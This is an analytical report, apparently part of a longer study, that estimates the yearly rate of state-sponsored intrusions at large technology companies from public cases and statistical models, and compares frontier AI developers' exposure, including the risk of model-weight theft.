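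The Yahoo breach would add one serious case. In March 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers they had allegedly paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, got into Yahoo's network and in late 2014 copied at least part of its user database. The copy allegedly contained information needed to forge login cookies for more than 500 million accounts. The group allegedly also stole Yahoo's source code for creating these cookies and accessed at least 6,500 accounts.

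The group used forged cookies to get into accounts without users' passwords, much as Storm-0558 used forged tokens nine years later. The accounts included those of Russian journalists, American and Russian officials, and employees of other internet providers that the group hoped to break into.

The case also shows how states and criminals can work together. Belan was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cyber criminals. Prosecutors say he used his access to search users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, and to collect contacts from 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. The intrusion still counts under the rule because the officers allegedly directed it. The department notes that the charges are accusations.

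Yahoo did not disclose the breach until September 2016, according to Courthouse News, and three months later it announced a separate hack from 2013 that had affected about a billion accounts. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined what remained of Yahoo after the sale $35 million. It found that Yahoo's security staff knew of the theft by December 2014, almost two years before the company told the public. The 2013 hack doesn't count because nobody has publicly tied it to a state on comparable evidence.

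Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code in the software of some of its firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. Another could let a skilled attacker decrypt customers' traffic. Someone had evidently altered the company's product, which is worse for its customers than a theft of source code. Press reports have since blamed Chinese hackers, but no government appears to have formally attributed the intrusion. Juniper is not one of the five companies, and even if it were, the evidence of a state's involvement would be too weak to meet the rule.

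The evidence is better for F5, a company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic to large organizations' applications. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that a nation-state intruder had kept long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP. The intruder took some source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. Some stolen files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 found no sign that the intruder had altered its code or its build and release process, and outside security companies reviewed that conclusion.

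F5 did not name a state. CISA also described the intruder as affiliated with a nation state, according to Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025). An alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives a secondhand report of an attribution to a China-based espionage group.

The next table lists state or possible state break-ins at companies outside the five:

| Company and year of entry | State | Attribution | What the intruders reached | Who noticed first | Dwell time |
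|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | China | Moderate | Secret keys for login devices | RSA | Unknown |
| Yahoo, 2014 | Russia | Strong, from an indictment | User database and code for login cookies | Yahoo | Less than a year, but the hackers kept access until September 2016 |
| Juniper, before 2015 | Unconfirmed | Press reports only | Product code, which they altered | Juniper | Unknown |
| FireEye, 2020 | Russia | Strong | Tools for testing customers' defenses | FireEye | Several months |
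| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2023 | Russia | Moderate | Email and files | Someone outside the company | About seven months for the email |
| Okta, 2023 | Unknown | None by Okta | Customers' files and login tokens | Customers | About three weeks until Okta confirmed it |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Not named | Weak | Source code, presumed stolen | Cloudflare | Nine days |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | Not named | Weak, though CISA also blamed a state | Source code and details of flaws | Not stated | "Long-term" |

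The second table shows what states take and how victims find out. It can't be used to calculate a rate of intrusion, because it includes only companies that someone broke into. A rate would require a list of all comparable suppliers, including those with no known intrusion.

### Tapped cables and recruited employees

A state can also get a company's data without breaking into its computers. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that American and British agencies had tapped the private links connecting Google's data centers to each other, and those connecting Yahoo's. The agencies read traffic as it passed along the cables, and nothing published shows that they entered the companies' servers. The tapping is therefore not a break-in under the rule, but someone who regards the links as part of a company's systems could reasonably add one event for each company.

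Saudi Arabia got data from Twitter by recruiting its staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes a complaint covering November 2014 to May 2015. The complaint alleges that Saudi officials persuaded two employees to look up information about users who had criticized the government, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that could help identify and find them. One of the employees, Ali Alzabarah, left the country the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and resigned by email on the way.

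A jury convicted the other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, a Saudi official had given him a luxury watch and two payments of $100,000 each. The court ordered him to forfeit $242,000 for the watch and the cash. That is far less than the $10 million that Nevo allows for a standard operation by a leading state agency.

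An appeals court upheld the former Twitter employee's conviction but ordered a judge to reconsider his sentence (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). That ruling doesn't cast doubt on his dealings with the Saudi official. A foreign state clearly obtained internal data, but the case belongs on a separate list because the defenses against a bribed employee differ from those against an outside hacker.

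Linwei Ding's theft of AI secrets from Google, which Aschenbrenner cited, is much weaker evidence about states. Ding was a software engineer on the infrastructure of Google's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and run large models. Descriptions of the stolen files don't mention model weights.

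In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

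The timing of the evidence seems to have mattered. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed to Ding's application for a talent program, in which he said he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* dates the application to late 2023 and quotes the judge as asking what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Even if Ding hoped to benefit the state later, that would not prove he had the same purpose when he copied the files.

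The Ding case therefore does not meet the rule, both because Ding already had access and because the court did not find the required link to a state. Claims that the case is proven Chinese state espionage rely on a verdict that the judge has partly overturned.

The Ding case is better evidence about insiders. Google has some of the best defenses against outside hackers, but for about nineteen months after Ding's first upload it did not notice that he was copying files about its AI systems. It became suspicious in December 2023 and took his laptop on January 4, 2024, the day before he planned to resign, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*. He uploaded the files to Google's own cloud service, and prosecutors said he got an intern to scan his badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

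### What victims never found or reported

Both tables include only intrusions that somebody noticed and made public. *Revealed* (Alperovitch, 2011) gives a rare view from the attackers' side. It analyzes logs from a server that one hacking group used in a campaign McAfee called Operation Shady RAT. The logs began in mid-2006, and McAfee identified 72 compromised organizations in them. The logs showed many more, but McAfee didn't have enough information to identify them.

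Eleven of the 72 were private companies in electronics, computer security, information technology, communications or similar fields. McAfee did not name them. Their compromises lasted 3 to 25 months, with a median of six. One was a US information technology company, compromised for seven months from April 2008. Outsiders can't tell whether it was one of the five companies in the count.

Alperovitch wasn't sure that most victims had understood how serious the intrusion was. Some may have removed the malware without checking what the hackers had taken. The number of victims in the logs rose from eight in 2006 to 38 in 2009, then fell to nine in 2011. He attributed the fall mainly to the group changing its tools and servers after security companies learned to detect them. Even the attackers' own logs can therefore understate a group's activity after it switches servers.

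The logs are weaker evidence for a rate of state intrusions than they appear. Alperovitch suspected a state because the group had hacked Olympic committees and the United Nations, which offered little commercial gain, but he didn't name one. He also claimed that every company of significant size with valuable secrets had been compromised or soon would be. A list of 72 victims can't establish that, and his employer, McAfee, sold protection against such attacks. The logs do show that one group could break into dozens of organizations over several years with very few of the intrusions becoming public.

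*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The victims included technology companies and providers of online software. Mandiant suspects that the intruders have links to China. They had gone undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases they had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so nobody could establish how they first got in.

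The intruders had sometimes removed their malware before anyone looked, and in several cases investigators found traces of it only in old backups. The intruders also stole copies of other victims' code repositories. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that many organizations would find current or past intrusions once they started looking, according to CyberScoop.

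The average of 393 days covers only discovered intrusions. It excludes those still in progress and those whose traces are gone, so the true average could be longer. An intrusion that began on December 1, 2025 and lasted 393 days would be discovered on December 29, 2026. The entries for 2025, and to a lesser extent for 2024, should therefore be treated as incomplete.

### Disclosure rules and the end of the review board

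A company may have good reason to delay announcing an intrusion, or may not explain the delay. F5 learned of its intruder on August 9, 2025 and told the public on October 15, more than nine weeks later. The Justice Department, which can permit a delay when disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, decided on September 12 that one was warranted. *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access* reports that the company would not explain why the department allowed it.

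F5's delay in disclosing its breach was legal under an SEC rule that took effect in December 2023. The rule required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, F5 used the exception in Item 1.05(c) of the form for such reports.

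Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both filed reports under the rule in January 2024, soon after it took effect. Any increase in public cases since 2023 may therefore partly reflect the new duty to report, and would not prove that states had become more successful. The rule also has large gaps, because it exempts companies with no publicly traded securities, lets the victim judge whether an intrusion is material, and doesn't require anyone to name the attacker.

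The rule was still in force when F5 filed its report in October 2025. In May of that year, several banking associations had petitioned the SEC to rescind the requirement, arguing in part that early disclosure could help attackers. If the SEC weakened it, counts for later years could fall even if the number of intrusions stayed the same.

The United States has also lost an official source of detailed accounts of intrusions. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Microsoft corrected its account of the Storm-0558 key only after repeated questions from the Board. If no comparable body can question a breached company and its customers, the company's account is more likely to go unchallenged.

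### When a company blames a state

The count is too low because some intrusions are undiscovered or unreported, though careless attribution can also inflate it. Alperovitch complained in 2011 that the term "advanced persistent threat", used for skilled and patient hackers, had lost much of its meaning. He blamed marketing by security companies, and victims who wanted to apply the label to anyone who had broken in.

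A breached company benefits when the attack is attributed to a state, because customers and investors may forgive losing to a foreign intelligence service more readily than failing to secure accounts. Even a correct attribution can be a poor excuse. Midnight Blizzard, for example, is a state group, but it got into Microsoft by guessing a password.

Before anyone had been charged, Yahoo also said it believed a state was behind the 2014 theft, according to City AM's *Yahoo hack*. The indictment later supported that claim, but it also alleged that the group got into the network through compromised employee accounts, a common method among ordinary criminals. A state's involvement is therefore not enough to determine whether better security would have stopped the attack.

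Cloudflare and F5 both blamed a nation state without naming it or publishing the evidence. They may well be right, and CISA supported F5's description, but outsiders can't check either claim against what is known about a particular group. Requiring a named state would remove both companies from the second table but keep all five entries for Google and Microsoft.

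## Calculating a yearly rate from the record

Five state intrusions at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft meet the rule for the count. The record covers twenty years, from 2006 to 2025, for each company except Meta, which has sixteen, for a total of 96 company-years. Five divided by 96 is about 0.052 intrusions per company per year, or about one every nineteen years at an average company.

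Five events is a small sample, so a little luck either way would have changed that figure noticeably. A simple statistical model gives a range for the rate and converts it into the chance of an intrusion over a given period.

### From a count to a probability

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that intrusions happen at a constant average rate, written λ, and that one intrusion makes the next neither more nor less likely. To get a probability from the rate, cut a period of t years into n short intervals. Each interval has a chance of about λt/n of containing an intrusion, so the chance that all of them are free of one is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. Therefore:

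chance of at least one intrusion in t years = 1 − exp(−λt)

The rate λ is unknown and has to be estimated from the record of k intrusions in T company-years. Under the Poisson model, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies this by a prior distribution over the possible rates. A common choice is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, because multiplying it by the Poisson term gives another gamma distribution.

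If the prior has parameters *a* and *b*, the new distribution has parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *T*, and its mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*), as course notes from Clark University show. *Conjugate beta and gamma priors* treats the prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* events in an exposure of *b*.

The calculation below sets a to 0.5 and b to zero, a standard choice known as the Jeffreys prior, so the result depends almost entirely on the data. The mean rate is then (k + 0.5)/T. The added 0.5 matters most when a company has no entries. Amazon, Apple and Meta together have none in 56 company-years, and a raw rate of zero would imply that no state could ever break into them. The formula instead gives 0.5/56, or about 0.9 percent a year.

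### The rate for the five companies

With five intrusions in 96 company-years, the mean rate is 5.5/96, or about 0.057 a year. At that rate, one company has about a 6 percent chance of at least one intrusion in one year, 16 percent in three years and 44 percent in ten.

The 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 0.020 to 0.114, so the three-year chance could be between 6 and 29 percent. *Interval Estimators for Poisson Mean* (Nadarajah, Alizadeh and Bagheri) compares seventeen ways to calculate such an interval and recommends different ones for different sample sizes and means. The choice makes little difference here, since a common method that uses no prior gives 0.017 to 0.122.

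Five companies observed for three years make fifteen company-years. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion among them would be 1 − exp(−0.057 × 15), or about 58 percent. Averaging over all the plausible rates, instead of using only the mean, lowers this to 55 percent. So a state will more likely than not break into at least one of the five within three years, though any particular company will probably escape. Because news coverage shows how often some large company gets hacked, it can easily lead people to overestimate the risk to a particular one.

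### How much the choice of cases matters

Several decisions behind the count could reasonably have gone the other way. The table recalculates the rate for each of them.

| Version of the count | Intrusions | Company-years | Yearly rate | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count, 2006–2025 | 5 | 96 | 0.057 | 16% |
| Start in 2009 | 5 | 84 | 0.065 | 18% |
| Start in 2010, which drops Aurora | 4 | 80 | 0.056 | 16% |
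| End in 2023 | 5 | 86 | 0.064 | 17% |
| Only strong attributions | 3 | 96 | 0.036 | 10% |
| SolarWinds and the 2021 Russian intrusion as one operation | 4 | 96 | 0.047 | 13% |
| Storm-0558 as two intrusions | 6 | 96 | 0.068 | 18% |
| Add Yahoo until its sale | 6 | 107 | 0.061 | 17% |
| Count the 2013 malware at three companies as a state's work | 8 | 96 | 0.089 | 23% |

Starting the record later to exclude Aurora hardly changes the rate, because doing so also removes sixteen company-years in which no other intrusion came to light. Every version of the estimate stays within the 6 to 29 percent range that the small sample allows. Whether a particular case belongs in the count therefore matters less than it seems, as long as the companies aren't chosen because they were breached.

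The version that ends in 2023 allows for intrusions that have happened but not yet surfaced. Insurers face the same problem with claims and call such cases "incurred but not reported". *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) develops a method to estimate the number of such data breaches. Delayed reporting can create a false decline at the end of a series. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), incidents appeared to drop in the last quarter of 2024, but a second source that follows the news had more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter, enough to make up the difference.

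Splitting the period makes a much larger difference. There was one counted intrusion in 66 company-years from 2006 to 2019, and there were four in 30 from 2020 to 2025. With the extra half added to each count, the yearly rates are 0.023 and 0.15, and the chances of an intrusion within three years are 7 and 36 percent.

The later figure may be closer to today's risk, but it deserves some suspicion because the 2020 start date was chosen with SolarWinds already known, and all four of the later intrusions happened at Microsoft. Wider studies of breaches don't settle whether the risk has risen. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) examined notices published by US state attorneys general and found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and increased afterwards. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found growth of 8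 to 19 percent a year in large hacks between 2005 and 2017. But the 2025 Cyentia Institute study found that the yearly chance of an incident at companies with more than $100 billion in revenue had fallen since 2008, by half according to its summary and by a third according to its main text. All three studies cover incidents of every origin, so a change in state activity could easily fail to show up in their results.

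### Correcting for intrusions that stayed secret

An undercount makes the recorded rate lower than the true rate by a predictable factor. Binghamton University's *EECE 522 Notes 24a Bayesian Example* describes a radioactive source and a faulty Geiger counter that registers each particle with probability p. If the particles arrive as a Poisson process and the counter misses them independently, the recorded particles also form a Poisson process, with p times the true rate. Dividing the recorded rate by p therefore gives the true rate.

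If half of all state intrusions become public, the rate for the five companies doubles to about 0.115 intrusions per company per year. A given company's chance of an intrusion within three years then rises to about 29 percent, with a range from 11 to 50 percent. That chance is about 50 percent if only a quarter of intrusions become public, and about 82 percent if one in ten does.

This correction changes the estimate more than any row of the table, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody knows the true number of state intrusions, so there is nothing to check the public record against. The figure of one in ten comes from Aurora's targets and is probably too low for five companies that investors, journalists and governments watch closely.

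The misses are unlikely to be independent either. The record will undercount intrusions by the groups that hide best, however many years it covers. It will also miss a larger share of minor footholds than of major thefts, so dividing the count for every kind of intrusion by the same p would overcorrect the count of thefts.

### Is Microsoft an outlier?

Four of the five entries are intrusions into Microsoft. Its raw rate is four in twenty years, or 0.20 a year. The other four companies together had one intrusion in 76 company-years, or about 0.013 a year, roughly a fifteenth of Microsoft's rate. Over three years, these rates imply a chance of at least one intrusion of about 45 percent for Microsoft and 4 percent for each of the others. A critic could therefore object that the pooled rate describes no actual company and mostly measures how badly Microsoft defended itself.

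The best evidence for this objection is the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture. That criticism rests partly on a comparison with other cloud providers, so it adds information that the count doesn't include.

The count alone is not conclusive evidence that risk differs between companies. If every company-year carried the same risk and the five intrusions were independent, the chance that one company would have at least four of them is about 3.5 percent, which suggests a real difference. But one Russian group carried out three of the four intrusions at Microsoft. If those three reflect a single decision to keep targeting Microsoft, the record contains only three independent events, two of them at Microsoft. Chance alone would put at least two of three events at the same company about half the time.

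Microsoft may also have attracted more attempts. It stores government email, so foreign intelligence services have a reason to keep targeting it that they don't have with Apple. A high rate of intrusions can result from many attempts, weak defenses or both, and we can't tell which from the count.

Defenders of the pooled rate reply that nobody knows beforehand which company is the weak one, and the record supports them. At the end of 2019, the same count would have contained one intrusion, at Google, and Microsoft would have gone fourteen years without one. Anyone judging by that history would have picked Google as the weak company, but in the next six years Microsoft had four intrusions and Google had none.

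If one company in five is weak and we don't know which, the estimate for any one company is a weighted average of the two possibilities. At the raw rates, a weak company has a 45 percent chance of an intrusion over three years and any other company has a 4 percent chance, so the average is about 12 percent. Using the pooled raw rate of 0.052 a year for every company gives 14 percent. The objection therefore barely changes the estimate for an unknown company, even if it is entirely correct about Microsoft.

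The reply works only for someone without inside knowledge of the company's security. Outsiders could not see that Microsoft had neglected key rotation, but an inspector would easily have noticed. Someone who has an inspector's report on a company should therefore give the pooled average much less weight.

The gamma formula can also combine the pooled rate with each company's own record. Suppose, using an invented weight, that the pooled rate of 0.057 counts as much as ten company-years of a company's own record. Microsoft's estimate is then (0.57 + 4)/(10 + 20), or about 0.15 a year, and Apple's is 0.57/30, or about 0.02. Apple's clean record lowers its estimate without implying that it can't be breached. Microsoft's four intrusions raise its estimate, but not to the 0.2 a year that its own record gives. These estimates are rough because each company's record is also counted in the pooled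 rate.

### Attackers who return and suppliers in common

The Poisson model assumes that intrusions are independent, but they often aren't. The five entries may be the work of only two groups. Midnight Blizzard accounts for three, and Google's analysts tied Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for more than twenty years. A group that lasts this long learns from each operation, keeps what it stole and can try the same target again.

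An intruder can also use what it steals from one victim to attack the next. *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Russia-linked group Star Blizzard took data and identities from a US organization in late 2025 and used them to trick and compromise another.

Shared suppliers connect companies that have no dealings with one another, as SolarWinds did with Microsoft and FireEye. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a recent attack on ConnectWise, an IT services company. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used an AI tool to speed up the attack, then abused application credentials in several organizations' Microsoft 365 environments.

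Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack* adds that the campaign targeted hundreds of organizations and most attempts failed, though the group gained lasting, high-level access at many. ConnectWise's chief executive blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state and warned that the company's containment measures would not remove access the intruders had already established at customers. An analyst who counted each of those customers as an independent event would count one success many times.

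Dependence between intrusions does not change the average number per company-year, which is a count divided by an exposure. But when intrusions come in clusters, more periods pass with none. The five companies should expect about 0.86 intrusions in three years, which gives a 58 percent chance of at least one if intrusions occur independently. If intrusions always came in pairs, the companies should expect 0.43 pairs, and the chance of at least one intrusion would fall to about 35 percent.

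Clustering also makes the rate less certain. If the five entries are only as informative as two independent events, the interval around the yearly rate of 0.057 widens to roughly 0.01 to 0.15. The chance of at least one intrusion at a given company over three years would then be about 3 to 36 percent, before any correction for secrecy.

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, have had the same difficulty. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) treats incidents as independent across firms only if they concern a single firm. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes how the field moved from Poisson models to models in which attacks set off further attacks, and then to models borrowed from epidemiology.

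*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) uses a model in which the attack rate depends on earlier events. In the basic form, the rate at time t is λ₀ + Σφ(t − Tₙ), where λ₀ is the baseline rate of spontaneous attacks. Each past attack, at time Tₙ, adds a term φ that typically shrinks over time. The extended model adds a similar term for the publication of software flaws, which many attackers can exploit at once.

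They used simulated data to test what happens when an analyst ignores the published flaws. Each simulated attack triggered 0.71 further attacks on average. A model that left out the flaws gave an estimate of 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit, while the full model gave 0.69. Apparent contagion can therefore come from a common cause. Five intrusions in twenty years are far too few to fit such a model, so this report treats dependence between intrusions at the five companies as a reason for caution and does not estimate it.

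A Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean, and researchers disagree about whether counts of the largest breaches vary more than that. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* summarizes an earlier analysis in which breaches in general varied more than a Poisson model allows, but those of over 500,000 records fitted it. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* found excess variation in large hacks too. Its model gives the number of hacks a variance of μ + μ²/θ, where μ is the mean and a small θ means strong clustering.

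### A yearly rate and the share ever breached

Two of the five companies, or 40 percent, had a known state intrusion in the period. That sounds more alarming than 5.7 percent a year, but both figures come from the same record. The 40 percent share grows as the period gets longer and doesn't count repeated intrusions, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate without being converted first.

If every company had the same constant rate, a 40 percent share over twenty years would correspond to −ln(0.6)/20, or about 0.026 a year. That is less than half the rate from the count, because Microsoft appears four times in the count but only once in the share. If every company had a rate of 0.057, one would expect about 68 percent of them, or three to four of the five, to have had an intrusion within twenty years.

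The same gap appears in a much larger sample. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue. About 24 percent had a publicly known incident in an average year, and just over 60 percent had at least one within the decade. If each company had faced an independent 24 percent chance every year, about 94 percent would have had one, so many companies must have been hit repeatedly. Calculating a yearly rate from the 60 percent under the same assumption gives only about 9 percent.

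For an AI developer, the yearly rate is usually more useful than the share of companies that got through a given period without an intrusion, because the rate can be applied to any period.

### What published breach studies measure

Several published studies estimate how often companies suffer cyber incidents. Their figures for the largest companies are much higher than 5.7 percent, but the studies count different events. The Cyentia Institute, for example, included data theft, ransomware, attacks that knock a website offline, and lost or stolen laptops.

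Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) puts the yearly chance of at least one publicly known incident at 29 percent for companies with more than $100 billion in revenue, a bracket that now includes all five companies in the count. That is about five times the chance of a known state intrusion. The comparison is a useful check, because the rate of state intrusions should be lower than the rate of all incidents. It doesn't measure the share of incidents that states cause, because the two figures cover different companies and years.

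The 2022 study also shows that a single Poisson rate fits large companies poorly. Under that model, a 29 percent chance of one or more incidents implies about a 5 percent chance of two or more, but the study's estimate is 9 percent. The study tried several distributions and chose the Poisson log-normal, in which each company has its own rate and a few companies have much higher rates than the rest. If rates vary this way, Microsoft's place in the count of five would be unremarkable.

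The choice of method can affect the estimated rate more than anything else. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the institute's first study put the yearly chance for companies above $100 billion at just over 75 percent. Two years later, using data from the same supplier, the institute put it at 29 percent. The real risk is unlikely to have fallen that fast, so most of the difference probably comes from changes in the calculation.

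The yearly rate depends heavily on which organizations are in the denominator. In 2025 the Cyentia Institute estimated that a typical organization has a 9.3 percent chance of an incident in a year, up from 2.5 percent in 2008. It divided only by organizations that already had an incident in its database, because nobody knows how many organizations exist. The institute acknowledges that this leaves out some very secure or lucky organizations. It prefers the higher figure as safer for managing risk, although a base rate calculated this way is too high. The fixed list of five companies avoids this problem, but the sample is tiny.

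None of these figures can be narrowed down to intrusions by states. The 2025 study notes that public disclosures usually don't identify who was responsible. Insurance data are even less useful for companies of this size. Of the 10,402 claims in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 98 percent came from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the method used here. It fits a Poisson model to the number of events per company per year. Of more than 132,000 events, it keeps only the 3,792 with a recorded financial loss and full details of the company. That suits insurers, who pay for losses, but espionage often causes no financial loss that anyone can record. An intrusion in which a spy agency quietly copied source code or read executives' email could therefore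 easily be missing from the data, even if the victim had announced it.

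## How frontier AI developers compare with the companies in the record

The yearly rate of about 5.7 percent is based on Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. That group includes two frontier developers, since Google owns Google DeepMind and Meta trains its own models. Anyone who applies the rate to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are outside the group, has to judge how closely they resemble the five companies.

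Even for Google DeepMind and Meta, the rate covers the parent company as a whole. A state that wants customers' email may break into Google without accessing its AI models. Meta's clean record since 2010 mostly covers years before it had a large language model to steal.

OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on companies in the record for rented computing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where it serves its main models. OpenAI has long used Microsoft's data centers. An intruder at a cloud company might therefore reach a developer's systems without attacking the developer.

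Suppose a developer uses three cloud companies, each with 0.057 intrusions a year, and one intrusion in twenty (an invented figure) spreads to the developer's part of the cloud. That adds 3 × 0.057 / 20, or a little under 1 percentage point a year, to the developer's own risk. This is modest, but the developer has limited power to reduce it, and a single intrusion at Microsoft could affect two developers at once.

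### Factor by factor

| Factor | How OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the five companies | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | Younger and probably much smaller | Up, partly offset by having less to defend |
| Speed of growth | New computing capacity from several providers at once | Up |
| Old systems | Few that are more than ten years old | Down, by less each year |
| People with access | Fewer employees, but many outside contractors | Unclear |
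| Suppliers | Data centers and training data from other companies | Up |
| Value to states | Less customer email, more valuable research | Up since 2024 |

Neither developer appears to publish the size of its security team. Microsoft's reform program alone took the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, almost certainly more people than either developer employs. But Microsoft has far more to protect. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 forgotten accounts had a 63 percent chance that at least one was open to a guessed password, and with 100 the chance is about 10 percent.

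Growth makes AI developers harder to secure. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company expects protecting its model weights to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. Cloudflare's mistake in São Paulo, where a server was installed without one of the company's access rules, could recur at each new data center.

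The developers' best advantage is that they are young. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test account, and Storm-0558 used a key that Microsoft should have retired. A company founded in 2021, as Anthropic was, has had less time to accumulate old accounts and keys. This advantage won't last. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, is already slightly older than the key stolen from Microsoft.

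The number of people with access is harder to estimate. The two companies have far fewer employees than Microsoft or Amazon, but the August report also covers about 50,000 people who worked with Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. They could use the models but not copy the weights. Anthropic defines a *sophisticated insider* as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Read literally, that could include staff at the cloud companies whose machines run the models, and outsiders can't tell how many there are.

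Workers at vendors have already gained unauthorized access to a frontier developer's models. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They used it to run several Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took model weights or broke into Anthropic's core networks.

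Another supplier, Mercor, recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Criminals stole data from it in 2026, and the newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Mercor had paid a ransom. It was unclear whether the hackers would sell or release the data anyway. A state could target the same kind of supplier, much as intruders stole from RSA and then used what they took against Lockheed Martin.

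### How much states want what the developers have

Aschenbrenner's 2024 doubt that Beijing had grasped what was at stake in AI is much harder to hold now. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. According to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, published by the Taiwanese outlet udn, the agency's concern is that a rival government that stole or rediscovered these findings could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

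Spy agencies have spent decades trying to read encrypted messages, which gives them a reason to break into an AI developer even if they don't plan to run a stolen model. They would want its research, which an intruder could find in documents and email.

There is also some direct evidence of demand for the models. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. The usual method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic argues that as it closes off such routes, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. That is plausible for a company that wants a cheap copy, but it applies less to an intelligence agency, whose interest in a developer doesn't depend on the price of legitimate access.

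However, AI developers store nothing equivalent to the government email that Microsoft holds. Three of the four intrusions counted against Microsoft reached email or customers' account information. If states attacked Microsoft mainly for its customers, some of the attempts that produced the old rate would not have been aimed at an AI developer.

### The developers' own accounts of their security

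Anthropic is unusually open about which attackers it cannot stop. Its strongest current safeguards, called ASL-3, aim to protect model weights against most attackers. The February 2026 report puts three groups outside that aim:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of flaws or by recruiting an employee
- about ten non-state groups with resources or backing comparable to a state's
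- sophisticated insiders

According to the report, defending against such insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, Anthropic repeated that it did not meet that standard and added that no other frontier developer did either. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own security but is very unlikely to have inspected its competitors' in the same detail.

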